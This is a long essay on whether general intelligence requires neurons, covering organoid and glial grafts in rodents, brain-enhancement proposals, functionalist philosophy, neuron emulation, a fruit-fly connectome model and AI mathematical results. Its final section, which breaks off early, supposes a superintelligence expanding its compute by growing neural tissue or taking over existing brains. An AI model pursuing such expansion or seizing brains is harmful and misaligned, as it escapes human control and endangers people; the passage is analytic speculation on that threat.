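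### Human organoids in rats

Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, grafted human organoids into the part of the rat cortex that handles touch. They used rats three to seven days old because the animals' own long-range axons were still growing into that area and could connect with the graft. The rats had no thymus, so their immune systems could not reject human tissue.

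About two months later, scans showed a graft in 81 per cent of the animals. Over three months the grafts grew ninefold in volume, which made them about twice as wide. By eight months, the cell bodies of their neurons were 1.5 times as wide as those of matching neurons in a dish, and the total length of their branches was six times as great. Neurons grown from patients with Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disorder, branched abnormally in the rats but not in a dish. Experiments on cultured cells can therefore fail to show how the same cells would behave in a brain.

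When the researchers moved the whiskers of anaesthetised rats, about 54 per cent of the human neurons they tested in the grafts fired more, though this amounted to only 13 neurons in three rats. The response peaked after about 650 milliseconds, whereas a rat's own touch cortex responds within a few hundredths of a second. The grafts also produced spontaneous bursts lasting about half a second, in which nearly three quarters of the recorded neurons took part. A touch may simply have set off one of these bursts, in which case the graft's activity would have carried little information about the touch beyond the fact that it occurred.

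To see whether a graft could influence behaviour, Revah and colleagues gave the human neurons a gene that makes them fire in blue light, and ran an optical fibre into the graft. Thirsty rats got water if they licked during five seconds of blue light, but not if they licked during red light. After 15 days, eight of nine rats had learned to lick more during the blue light. None of the nine control rats, whose grafts did not respond to light, learned to do this, so the successful rats must have been detecting the activity of the human neurons.

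This result shows that signals from human tissue can reach the circuits a rat uses to seek rewards. But the graft served only as a cue. A laser switched it on, and the rat learned to lick in response, as any rat could learn to do with a lamp in its cage. The researchers found no memory problems in the grafted rats, but did not report that these rats learned or remembered better than ordinary ones.

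The grafts also lacked the cortex's usual layers and inhibitory neurons, so a host can supply tissue with blood and signals without giving it the structure of a normal brain.

### Rat neurons in mice

Donor cells integrate better if they are added before the host has a brain. In *Functional sensory circuits built from neurons of two species*, Throesch, bin Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) injected rat stem cells into mouse embryos that were a few days old and still balls of cells. About 7 per cent of the injected embryos became pups with cells from both species. The rat cells spread through the brain and formed working synapses with mouse neurons.

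Rat cortical neurons normally form a day or two later than a mouse's, but in these animals they formed on the mouse's schedule. The human neurons in Revah's rats developed closer to the human schedule. After seven or eight months, their gene activity most resembled that of a human brain shortly before birth. Adding human cells early enough in the host's development might therefore speed up their slow growth, but rats and mice differ by only a day or two, far less than either differs from humans.

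Throesch and colleagues also tested whether mice could use the rat neurons to smell. They killed the neurons that detect smells in some mice and silenced them with a toxin in others. According to Scientific American, mice that could not smell failed to find mini Oreos buried in their bedding, but mice with rat neurons in place of their own dug them up. The rat neurons worked less well than replacement neurons from other mice. They also helped less in mice whose own neurons were silenced than in mice whose own neurons were killed. Kristin Baldwin, who led the work, concluded that adding neurons "isn't plug and play", according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center.

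That is discouraging for anyone who wants to improve a healthy brain, which has no empty places for new cells to fill. Researchers also have little control over where the new cells go. Columbia University's *With Hybrid Brains, These Mice Smell Like a Rat* describes their distribution as random, and Throesch and colleagues found that the share of rat cells in a brain region could range from 0.01 to 87 per cent.

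A companion study replaced much more of the brain. Science News' *Rat cells grew in mice brains, and helped sniff out cookies* (2024) reports that researchers disabled a gene that mice need to grow a forebrain, a defect that usually kills them, and that rat stem cells helped to form the missing tissue. Neurons from another species can evidently build a large part of a working brain. One of the scientists told ZME Science that the mice did not behave unusually, but added that there are no good tests for telling a rat's behaviour from a mouse's.

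Other grafts have repaired damage. Human organoids restored some vision in rats, according to the review *Human Brain Organoids*. Midbrain-like organoids partly restored movement in mice with Parkinson's-like damage, according to *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication*. These experiments compare treated animals with injured ones, so they can't show whether a graft would help a healthy animal.

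### The graft that made mice learn faster

One graft did make mice better than unaltered mice at several tests of learning, but it consisted of glia rather than neurons. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues at the University of Rochester injected newborn mice with human glial progenitors, the cells that turn into astrocytes and other glia. Science News' *Mice get brain boost from transplanted human tissue* (2013) reports that human astrocytes had replaced many of the mice's own by the time they were six months old. Other mice received mouse progenitors to test whether extra cells alone could explain any benefit.

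The mice with human cells were quicker than both that group and untreated mice to learn a maze, to notice that an object had moved, and to associate a sound with a mild electric shock, according to the commentary *Clever glia* (Spitzer, Agathou and Karadottir, 2013). For example, a normal mouse might need four or five attempts to learn the maze and a mouse with human cells only two, according to an NPR report carried by WFDD (2013). In the shock test, the other mice needed several trials, while those with human cells learned the association almost at once.

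Human astrocytes are larger than mouse astrocytes and pass calcium signals between them about three times as fast. Davila, Thibault and colleagues (2013) explain in *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* that human astrocytes in the mouse brain released TNF-alpha, a signalling molecule that led nearby mouse neurons to add glutamate receptors. It then took less activity to strengthen the mouse's synapses, and the strengthening lasted longer.

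This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that astrocytes alone caused the improvement. Many of the injected cells never matured, and Davila and colleagues point out that these may have contributed. It is also unclear whether the cells had to be human. Huffington Post's *Mouse-Human Brain Mashup Makes Mice Smarter, May Help Explain How We Evolved* (2013) notes that other primates' astrocytes might have the same effect. Greater fearfulness could explain why the mice learned to fear a sound faster, but it less easily explains their results with the maze and the moved object.

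Later grafts of human glia had mixed effects on mice, and much depended on whose cells were used. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, the improvement was associated with a mutation in the human cells that causes an inherited form of Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers urge caution in interpreting the result. In *Astrocytes derived from ASD individuals alter behavior and destabilize neuronal activity*, mice with astrocytes grown from autistic people had worse memory than mice with astrocytes from other donors.

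Even if the 2013 result is entirely right, the same operation would do little for a person, who already has human astrocytes. We would need cells that work better than our own. Zehr (2015), in *Future think*, suggests looking for them in other animals. TsviBT, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, considers transplanting bird neurons and calls it risky and unlikely to work.

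Another risk is that grafted cells will spread. Zehr reports that in a later experiment from the Rochester laboratories, almost all the glial progenitors in the mice's forebrains were human after a year. The human cells had displaced the mouse cells, which surprised the researchers. Such displacement would be a serious concern in a person whose original cells were healthy.

### Four proposals for people

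TsviBT wants to produce people seven standard deviations above the average in problem-solving ability. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and it corresponds to an IQ of about 205, if the scale is still meaningful that high. The *Overview* favours genetic engineering of embryos, but also describes four ways to add tissue or connections to an existing brain.

The simplest approach is to grow more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and put them into someone's brain. The surgery would be risky, and nobody knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality or arrange them properly. Tissue from a donor might be better arranged, but TsviBT calls that option more gruesome. A hundred million neurons would also add only about 0.6 per cent to the cortex's 16 billion, and adding a tenth would take 1.6 billion.

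The age of the brain is another problem. Revah and colleagues operated on newborn rats, whose brains were still forming their connections. One reader of the essay, who had spent a few years researching brain enhancement, warned that it is very difficult to get new neurons to connect correctly in an adult, and that badly connected neurons do more harm than missing ones.

A second proposal is to keep the extra tissue in a vat and connect it to the brain through electrodes. Its size would then be limited by its life support rather than by the skull. But researchers would first have to grow tissue that was useful for thinking. TsviBT doubts that neurons in today's organoids are close enough to those in real brains, particularly in the slow changes that take place over minutes or days.

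TsviBT suggests putting living tissue in the vat, even though a computer would be easier to maintain, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help a brain solve hard problems. Neurons might not need one, since they evolved to organise themselves around signals from other neurons.

The same reasoning applies to linking two people's brains. They could share thoughts without speech, which is slow and leaves out whatever a person cannot put into words. Brains share no common format, as Bostrom objects, but two brains might learn to interpret each other's signals, as a child's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes. TsviBT is unsure how much linking brains would help with difficult problems. It could work with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as other kinds of implant, which makes it worth trying early.

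Researchers have built very simple links between brains. In an experiment Zehr describes, electrodes recorded activity from one rat's brain during a task, and a computer sent a matching pattern of pulses to the brain of another rat in a distant laboratory. The second rat tended to make the same choices as the first. In a human version, researchers read one person's brain signals through the scalp and used magnetic pulses to pass simple messages to another person. Both links carried much less information than a spoken sentence can, and neither pair solved a problem that one brain could not have solved alone.

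In the last proposal, surgeons would place electrodes in several areas of one person's brain and connect the areas electronically. The connections would supplement the long axons of the white matter without adding neurons.

### What electrodes do to a brain

All of these proposals except the graft depend on electrodes, which at present kill more neurons than they record. Neuroscientists sometimes call the number of neurons killed for each one recorded the "butcher number". If each electrode killed ten neurons, a million electrodes would kill 10 million, which is less than 0.1% of the neurons in the cortex. But the losses could do more harm than that percentage suggests, because they would be concentrated around the electrodes, in areas that surgeons had chosen for their importance to thinking. Inflammation around an implant can also shorten its working life.

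The number of connections is another limit. TsviBT thinks a major improvement would take a million connections, but today's implants each have fewer than 10,000, so a person would need over a hundred implants.

Electrodes are also poor substitutes for synapses. At a synapse, the receiving neuron often sends chemical signals back to the neuron that stimulated it, and these may help both of them learn. A wire that carries only spikes would leave those signals out, so a million electronic connections might be less useful than a million natural ones.

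The reader who warned about badly connected neurons is more hopeful about implants. Surgeons usually put implants in areas that handle movement or the senses, because they are trying to restore a lost ability and understand those areas best. The lack of any great gain in intelligence so far is therefore weak evidence about what implants could do in other areas of the brain.

### Whether neurons or connections are scarcer

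TsviBT suspects that a brain is limited mainly by how well its distant parts communicate, in which case adding neurons would achieve little. White matter, which connects those parts, makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and about half of a human's. It uses so much space and energy that it must have brought some advantage.

The same reader replied that volume is misleading, because long axons are thick and there are surprisingly few of them. One estimate, based on brain scans and microscope counts of fibres, is that about 6,200 axons connect a typical pair of areas in the same half of the cortex, and about 1,300 connect a typical pair in opposite halves. If so, 10,000 electronic connections could more than double the number of connections between two areas, provided each reached a suitable neuron. The reader thought that six implants with 1,000 to 10,000 connections each would probably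 be enough.

The two figures conflict less than they appear to. A few thousand connections might considerably strengthen the link between two areas, but improving communication across the whole cortex would require strengthening a great many links. The low count also fits either view of what limits thought. The brain may have few long axons because it needs no more, or because it lacks the space for more, even though they would help. An experimenter could test this by adding connections between two areas in some healthy animals and adding neurons in others, then comparing both groups with unaltered animals on problems that ordinary animals find hard.

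### Pigs instead of vats

The reader also proposed pigs as a cheaper source of brain tissue. A pig has a fairly large brain, lives for years and needs only a farm to keep it alive. The reader guessed that pigs would provide about 10,000 times as much brain tissue per dollar as growing neurons in a dish. The tissue would also be better organised, because it would have grown in a normal brain. Breeders could give the pigs human genes that affect how neurons develop, surgeons could fit young animals with implants, and a human volunteer could then try to use the pigs' brains as an extension of their own.

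TsviBT found the price compelling but doubted the quality of the pig tissue. TsviBT thought that with poor tissue and few connections, the project might resemble building a computer by training pigs to run around in patterns. Poor tissue might still be useful if it had an enormous number of connections to the human brain, so that many patches of pig cortex helped each small patch of human cortex. Two linked people might benefit from a narrow connection, since each can already think well.

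They also disagreed about the ethics. TsviBT worried that pigs with partly human neurons might come to think partly like humans, and that an animal could suffer if outside signals kept overriding its own brain. The reader answered that the pigs would live better than ordinary farm pigs. In the reader's experience, mice and rats do not seem to mind stimulation of the cortex, though they plainly hate sudden loud noises. That is some reassurance about brief experiments, but spending years as part of someone else's mind would be very different for a pig.

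The reader accepted that the scheme was impractical, a last resort that might help a handful of volunteers, and recommended trying a computer first. The reader estimated that a small artificial network might replace each column of cortical neurons with 80 to 90 per cent of its effectiveness, and engineers could change the program or add chips at any time. TsviBT doubts that a program could do this job. If the reader is right, a person would not need pigs, or any neurons beyond their own, to enlarge their mind.

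## Whether general intelligence needs a particular material

TsviBT and the reader disagreed about whether a program could replace a small piece of cortex. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over the more general question of whether anything other than neurons can do what neurons do.

The claim that the material of a mind doesn't matter could mean three different things. It could mean that other materials could in principle compute whatever a brain computes, that they could do so quickly and efficiently enough to be practical, or that a machine that did so would have the same mind as the person it copied, including any feelings. Building a superintelligence without neurons doesn't require the third and strongest claim to be true, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns ability and leaves open whether it is conscious. The machine wouldn't even need to copy the brain's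 computations exactly, as long as it solved problems at least as well.

### Putnam's octopus

In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers held that every mental state is identical to some physical state of the brain. Pain, for instance, might be the firing of a particular kind of nerve fibre. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. On this view, called functionalism, a state counts as pain because of its causes, such as injury, and its effects, such as crying out and protecting the injured part. Similarly, a mousetrap is defined by what it does, and people can build one from many materials.

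Putnam made the idea precise by describing an organism with a table. For each internal state s and each set of sensory inputs i, the table gives the probability of each possible next state s′ and each possible action a:

P(s′ | s, i) and P(a | s, i).

The table does not specify what the states are made of, so a brain and an electronic machine could have the same table. They would then have the same functional organisation.

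Putnam argued that the rival theory was too ambitious. Its supporters would have to find a single physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Any life on other planets that feels pain would have to share that state too. Putnam accepted that this was possible, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory covered every mental state, so one exception would refute it. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that there was one, and suggested hunger as a candidate.

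The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Some kinds of mental state can exist in physically different forms. (Philosophers call this multiple realisability.)
2. If a kind of mental state can exist in different physical forms, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

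The philosopher David Lewis replied that a mental state can be identical to a physical state within one kind of creature, so pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Similarly, two different numbers can both be "the winning lottery number" if one won this week and the other last week. Temperature also depends on one kind of molecular motion in a gas and a somewhat different kind in a solid. Lewis's reply may save the theory that human pain is a brain state, but it doesn't support the claim that minds require neurons, because it allows pain to be a different physical state in other creatures.

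A better objection is that all of Putnam's real examples have neurons. Mammals and octopuses show that very different nervous systems can support hunger, which is good evidence that a mind does not need a human brain's layout. But Putnam had only hypothetical creatures to support the further claim that a mind could run on something other than nerve cells.

The octopus may also be a weaker example than it looks. According to notes in Cao (2022), *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that people describe pain loosely and brains in detail, then conclude that the same pain occurs in different brains. Octopus and human brains have a lot in common if we describe them as loosely as we describe pain, and an octopus's pain probably differs from ours if we describe it in as much detail as we describe brains.

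Putnam later turned against functionalism. He argued in 1988 that two systems could share a mental state while in different computational states, so a program could not define a mind any more than a material could. If he was right, an intelligent machine would not have to run the brain's program.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

In 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells of a person's brain, one by one, with computer chips that had the same inputs and outputs. He thought the person would probably keep talking as before. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the idea in detail, mainly to argue that the person's experience would survive as well. To show that intelligence doesn't require neurons, the argument only has to establish that the person would keep talking sensibly.

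Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, denies that the chips could do exactly what the cells did. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two processes that used to finish together might no longer do so, and even small differences like these are differences in function. He therefore thinks that functional similarity comes in degrees, and that the idea of a "perfect functional duplicate" in another material does not really make sense. As more chips replaced cells, the small differences would add up, and the person's behaviour would change along with their internal processes.

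Chalmers answers this, as Godfrey-Smith reports, by pointing out that brains are noisy, so a neuron's response to a given signal varies within some range. A chip that stays within that range does as well as the neuron reliably can, and for cognitive abilities, Chalmers wrote, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change through use and never respond to the same stimulus in exactly the same way twice. The effects of these changes build up over time, so comparing a single response would miss them.

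Chalmers's answer is stronger on the narrower question of intelligence. Any two people's brains differ by much more than a few milliseconds in timing, and both people can be intelligent. Differences that build up would make the copy think differently from the original, but not necessarily worse. A copy that could no longer learn would be a serious failure, but engineers can build chips and programs that change with experience.

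Godfrey-Smith accepts much of this. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he argues that a robot can really perceive and learn, in a broad sense, though the details differ from those in a living creature. He rejects the philosopher John Searle's view that a computer only simulates such abilities. His main doubt is whether a computer's different kind of processing could produce experience like ours.

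### Parts with several jobs

Rosa Cao raises the more practical difficulty that the parts of a brain have several jobs at once, and the more jobs a part has, the fewer materials can do all of them. Philosophers' favourite examples of things that can be made from many materials, such as mousetraps, have only one simple job.

Her examples include much more than spikes. Nitric oxide, a gas, affects neurons by spreading through tissue instead of crossing a synapse. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. In fruit flies, astrocytes help control the startle response. A branch of a neuron can produce its own local spikes and release chemicals without much effect on the rest of the cell.

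We can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. To replace a part of the brain, a substitute must have all the effects that matter to the brain's functions, at the right speed.
2. In the brain, those effects are chemical and metabolic as well as electrical, and they depend on one another.
3. Few materials could have all of those effects together.
4. Therefore few materials, and perhaps only living tissue, could replace a brain's parts.

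Cao suspects that no set of green materials would have all the right chemical properties for a brain. If so, a green brain that worked like ours would be impossible, even though nobody thinks a brain works because of its colour.

A functionalist could reply that a computer doesn't need nitric oxide, because it can calculate what nitric oxide would do. Cao answers that such a simulation may be possible in theory but impossible with the time and space available. Simulating how two proteins interact for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing, and a brain contains many more proteins.

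This is a good argument against copying a brain molecule by molecule. It is a much weaker argument against building something equally intelligent, because a designer can choose which effects to keep. Some of the brain's chemistry keeps cells alive, and a machine without cells doesn't need it. The difficult part is finding out which effects also matter to thinking.

Cao limits her conclusion in a similar way. Her doubts apply to the whole range of mental states in a normal life, and she is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under controlled conditions. She also warns against the common argument that problem solving must be possible in any material because the same answer can be delivered in many forms. The process that produces the answer might still need a particular material. The warning is fair, but a superintelligence only has to achieve certain results,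 so a different process would be enough if it reached the same answers.

Her argument is also a problem for anyone who hopes to build a mind from cultured neurons. She notes that neurons grown in a dish have unusual sets of receptors, because they are exposed to different growth factors, and that slices of brain tissue often produce rhythms rarely seen in a living brain. If such details are essential to intelligence, the neurons would need conditions much like those in a living brain, which present biological computers are far from providing.

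### What follows from the cost of energy

Other critics use energy to argue against substrate independence, the view that thinking does not depend on any particular material. They argue that every real system needs energy to process information, and that the amount depends on the system's material. They conclude that information processing depends on the material too.

People who think the material matters reasonably object that a common argument against them ignores limits on memory and time. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary general-purpose machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation. Some writers infer that the material of a computer can't matter, since any general-purpose computer can do the same calculations as any other. But Turing's machine had unlimited memory and unlimited time, while real minds have to reach answers soon enough to use them. An animal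 that took an hour to recognise a predator would not survive, even if it always got the right answer.

However, "depends on" in the energy argument could mean either that some materials process information better than others or that only one material can do it. The first claim is true if changing the material changes the energy required, and it rules out absurd computers such as a network built from toilet paper. The second claim does not follow from the first, just as a flight's dependence on fuel does not mean that aircraft can use only one kind.

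Whether the energy argument rules out a silicon mind is therefore an empirical question. Brains and AI chips differ in efficiency and memory, which affects how much a silicon mind would cost. These differences would make one impossible only if nobody could supply enough power.

### Brain rhythms

Godfrey-Smith's positive proposal concerns waves of electrical activity that spread across large regions of the brain, which wiring diagrams leave out. These waves are slower than the spikes that neurons send to each other. They come from charged particles moving back and forth across cell membranes, often too weakly to set off a spike. Doctors record them from the scalp as brain waves. The waves influence when neurons fire and are themselves changed by that firing.

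*Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) describes evidence that similar rhythms accompany attention in very different animals. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates, and the flicker of the object a fly attended to appeared in its brain activity. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers used a reward circuit in the brain to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies were more likely to attend to it, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronized with its flicker instead of the larger object's.

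The fly experiment shows that the rhythm follows attention, but not that it helps produce attention. Many neuroscientists think such rhythms are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Pendulum clocks also fall into step with one another, so synchrony alone doesn't produce attention. Stronger evidence that rhythms play a role comes from people, who did better at memory tasks when researchers used an electrical device on the scalp to bring one slow rhythm into closer synchrony. But the philosopher Ned Block asked Godfrey-Smith why flickering electric lights don't obviously alter our experience if rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith called it a good question.

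Suppose the rhythms do help people remember and pay attention. Godfrey-Smith points out that a computer calculating a rhythm would not have the rhythm in its own hardware. This could matter if feeling depends on the physical rhythm, but it should matter much less for memory. If a rhythm works by making distant neurons fire together, a program can make the corresponding parts of a network act together. Godfrey-Smith suspects that a nervous system makes a big difference to feeling and only a fine-grained difference to intelligence.

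### Imitating one neuron

Experiments can test some of these claims. A first step is to measure how complex a replacement for a single neuron must be. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to predict when a neuron would spike, given the signals arriving at its synapses.

An artificial neural network with one hidden unit was enough to imitate the simplest standard model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets their effect fade over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The next test used a very detailed computer model of a large neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch, including its branches and several kinds of ion channel. Ordinary layered networks failed to imitate this model, but a type designed for signals that unfold over time succeeded with seven layers of 128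 channels each.

The network gave a higher rating to a millisecond with a spike than to one without in 99.1 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It also accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage of the cell body.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which organoids also needed for their coordinated bursts. The current through each receptor depends on the voltage around it, and therefore on which neighbouring synapses are active. This means the order and position of signals can matter as well as their number.

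*In the Spotlight*, published by the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences at the researchers' own university, translates the result into about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for each real one. Seven layers of 128 artificial neurons make 896, roughly the top of that range. The number measures how hard it is to imitate a biological neuron with artificial ones, not how much thinking the neuron does. Imitating artificial neurons with biological ones could be just as hard. Nobody has shown that a brain uses all of this complexity.

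The size of the network also depends on how exact the copy has to be. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that a four-layer network comes close to the best performance of the seven-layer network, which has 9.2 million adjustable numbers. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a neuron's output, but studies of that period tried to predict its average firing rate, not the timing of each spike. These differences illustrate Godfrey-Smith's point about degrees of similarity. Whether two layers are enough or seven are needed depends on whether thinking relies on the timing of spikes to the millisecond.

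Beniaguev and colleagues reproduced only part of what a neuron does. They copied a computer model of a neuron, so any errors in that model carried over. They tested how the cell responds to its inputs, not how its synapses change as it learns or how it reacts to chemicals such as nitric oxide. A score of 0.991 also leaves room for mistakes. For the simpler neuron, the researchers chose a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent per millisecond. That means about two false spikes a second, while a human neuron fires only about four times a second on average.

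On the other hand, the result weakens Cao's argument about the resources simulation requires, because a copy doesn't always have to reproduce every process below the level that matters. The trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated because it computed the output directly, without solving the equations for each patch of membrane. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes a similar use of artificial networks to speed up simulations of large circuits.

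Imitating a brain this way would still take a lot of hardware. Suppose each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons had its own network of 9.2 million numbers, stored at 4 bits each. Together they would take up about 74,000 terabytes, which would fill some 256,000 Rubin GPUs, or two-thirds of the number that would fit in Colossus 2. If every number had to be read once per simulated millisecond, the speed of the chips' memory would limit the imitation to about a fifteenth of a brain's speed. Neurons of the same type could perhaps share a network, which would greatly reduce the hardware needed. This rough calculation, which leaves out learning, suggests that imitating a cortex would be a very large engineering project but not physically impossible.

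### A working model of a fly's brain

To test whether a network of simplified cells behaves like a brain, researchers need to know how the cells connect. They can learn this from a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse in a piece of nervous tissue, made by photographing thin slices of the tissue with an electron microscope. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the connectome of an adult fruit fly to build a model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections.

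They gave every neuron the same very simple behaviour:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T and dg/dt = −g/τ.

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the effect of recent signals. Without input, v drifts back to its resting value V₀ of −52 millivolts over about T = 20 milliseconds, while g fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. Each incoming spike raises g if the sending neuron is excitatory and lowers it if the neuron is inhibitory, in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The researchers took almost all the values from earlier work on flies. They adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which was the same throughout the brain.

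Shiu and colleagues did not train the model. They switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and watched which others became active. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In the model, the sugar signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. At one level of stimulation, this happened in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it happened in 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's particular wiring.

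They then tested predictions on living flies. They had genetic tools for switching on 106 types of neuron in the feeding region with light, and compared what the flies did with what the model predicted:

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Most neurons in the region don't extend the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The stronger evidence for the model is that it identified ten of the fourteen types that do extend it.

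Earlier work had suggested that one little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons discourage feeding, but not strongly enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Experiments on real flies supported both predictions. The model also identified the main neurons in a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Without the set of 106, the figure was 84 per cent.

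The model leaves out glia, direct electrical connections between cells, the shapes of neurons, and the long-range chemical signals that change a fly's mood or hunger. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so it also lacks the spontaneous rhythms that interest Godfrey-Smith. It still predicted most of what happened in two circuits, so much of the biological detail on Cao's list was evidently unnecessary for that purpose.

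Some of the errors support Cao, however. One type of neuron that strongly affects feeding in real flies had no important effect in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene in those neurons that is needed to make certain signalling molecules, the flies fed less readily, as they did when the neurons were silenced altogether. These neurons probably work through a chemical signal that the model leaves out. Another error arose because neurons in the model were already inactive, so a neuron that works by inhibiting them could have no effect.

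The model is still far from being an emulated fly. Shiu and colleagues tested near-reflexive responses to taste and touch, and their model could not learn. They chose feeding partly because its whole circuit lies inside the mapped tissue. Most other behaviour was harder to study because the fibres from the brain to the rest of the body were incomplete in the map. They also doubt that the model gets precise timing right. In the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring researchers know well, anatomy alone does not predict how activity spreads.

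A human brain has about 675,000 times as many neurons as the fly model. The Blue Brain Project's very slow simulation of mouse neurons included much cellular detail, whereas Shiu's model used almost none. Nobody can tell from a fly how much detail a mouse or human emulation would need, since our neurons may do more individually and we depend much more on learning. If brain emulation succeeds, it will show directly that another material can do what a particular brain does, but intelligent machines may still be possible if it fails, because they don't have to be copies.

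### Machines that do not copy brains

The artificial neurons in today's AI models are much closer to the simple neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated with a single unit than to the detailed one. The models have no ion channels, glia or brain waves, so they could not do advanced reasoning if it required any of these.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models worked at the highest level in mathematics when they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

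A month later, AI models at Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

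The same ability extends to longer and more ordinary work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve software.

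These proofs are clear counterexamples to the claim that high-level reasoning needs neurons, and one would be enough to refute it. Both have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a proof is valid whether or not its author understood it as a person would. Someone could object that the models only appear to reason, but if producing new and correct proofs of famous problems does not count as reasoning, then "reasoning" no longer refers to the ability that a superintelligence would need.

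The models reason on silicon, even though they learned from human writing. Another objection is that this training means they got their intelligence from brains. This is a fair point about where the ability came from, and we have no example of silicon reaching this level without people to learn from. But students also learn from other people, and the proofs went beyond anything in the existing literature.

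These results also support Putnam's later view more than his original one. The models reached human-level mathematics without sharing the brain's material or, in any detail, its functional organisation. Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's objections about the difficulty of copying a brain therefore don't apply to them.

### Few examples and physical skill

In mathematics and software, unlike in much of life, a program can often check the answer. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. A model can learn from millions of attempts at such tasks, but nobody can rehearse a marriage or a war millions of times. Someone could therefore still argue that neurons are necessary for judgement in situations that rarely repeat, where a learner has only a few examples.

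Children learn from far fewer words than language models do, which gives this argument some support. But the cells may not be the cause, since better training on the same chips reduces the difference. To show that neurons are necessary, someone would have to identify a step in human learning that software cannot perform with a practical amount of computation. No one has yet shown that any of Cao's examples is such a step, though the chemical signals that control when synapses change are worth investigating.

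Physical skills such as catching a ball depend on timing, whereas a proof is just as good if it arrives a day late. Cao notes that many mental abilities depend on responding at the right speed and staying in step with outside events, so her argument should be strongest for physical skills. Yet the timing favours electronics, because a chip can easily delay its signals to suit a slow arm, while a neuron can't speed up to match a fast one.

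Living tissue is impressively compact. A fruit fly walks, flies, feeds and cleans itself with a brain of fewer than 130,000 neurons, by the model's count. The 2026 proofs don't show whether a chip of similar size and power could control a body as well. A wiring-based model could offer a more direct comparison if researchers filled in the missing fibres leading to the body, connected the model to a robot or simulated fly, and tested it on new tasks. If it could walk but not adapt to an injured leg, for example, they could add the missing chemical signals one at a time and see which ones restored that ability.

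## Whether a superintelligence would use or rewire neural tissue

A superintelligence that could do all its work on chips wouldn't need neurons, but it might still use them if they did some of that work more cheaply. This section assumes that it wants as much useful thinking as it can get for its money and doesn't care what its hardware is made of. To expand, it could grow new neural tissue, take over existing brains or make more chips.

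### What neurons offer

Neural tissue builds itself. A chip factory needs extremely precise machines and materials from around the world, whereas stem cells need warmth, oxygen, nutrients and the right chemical signals to turn into neurons. The neurons then connect to one another on their own and replace their worn-out proteins as they work.

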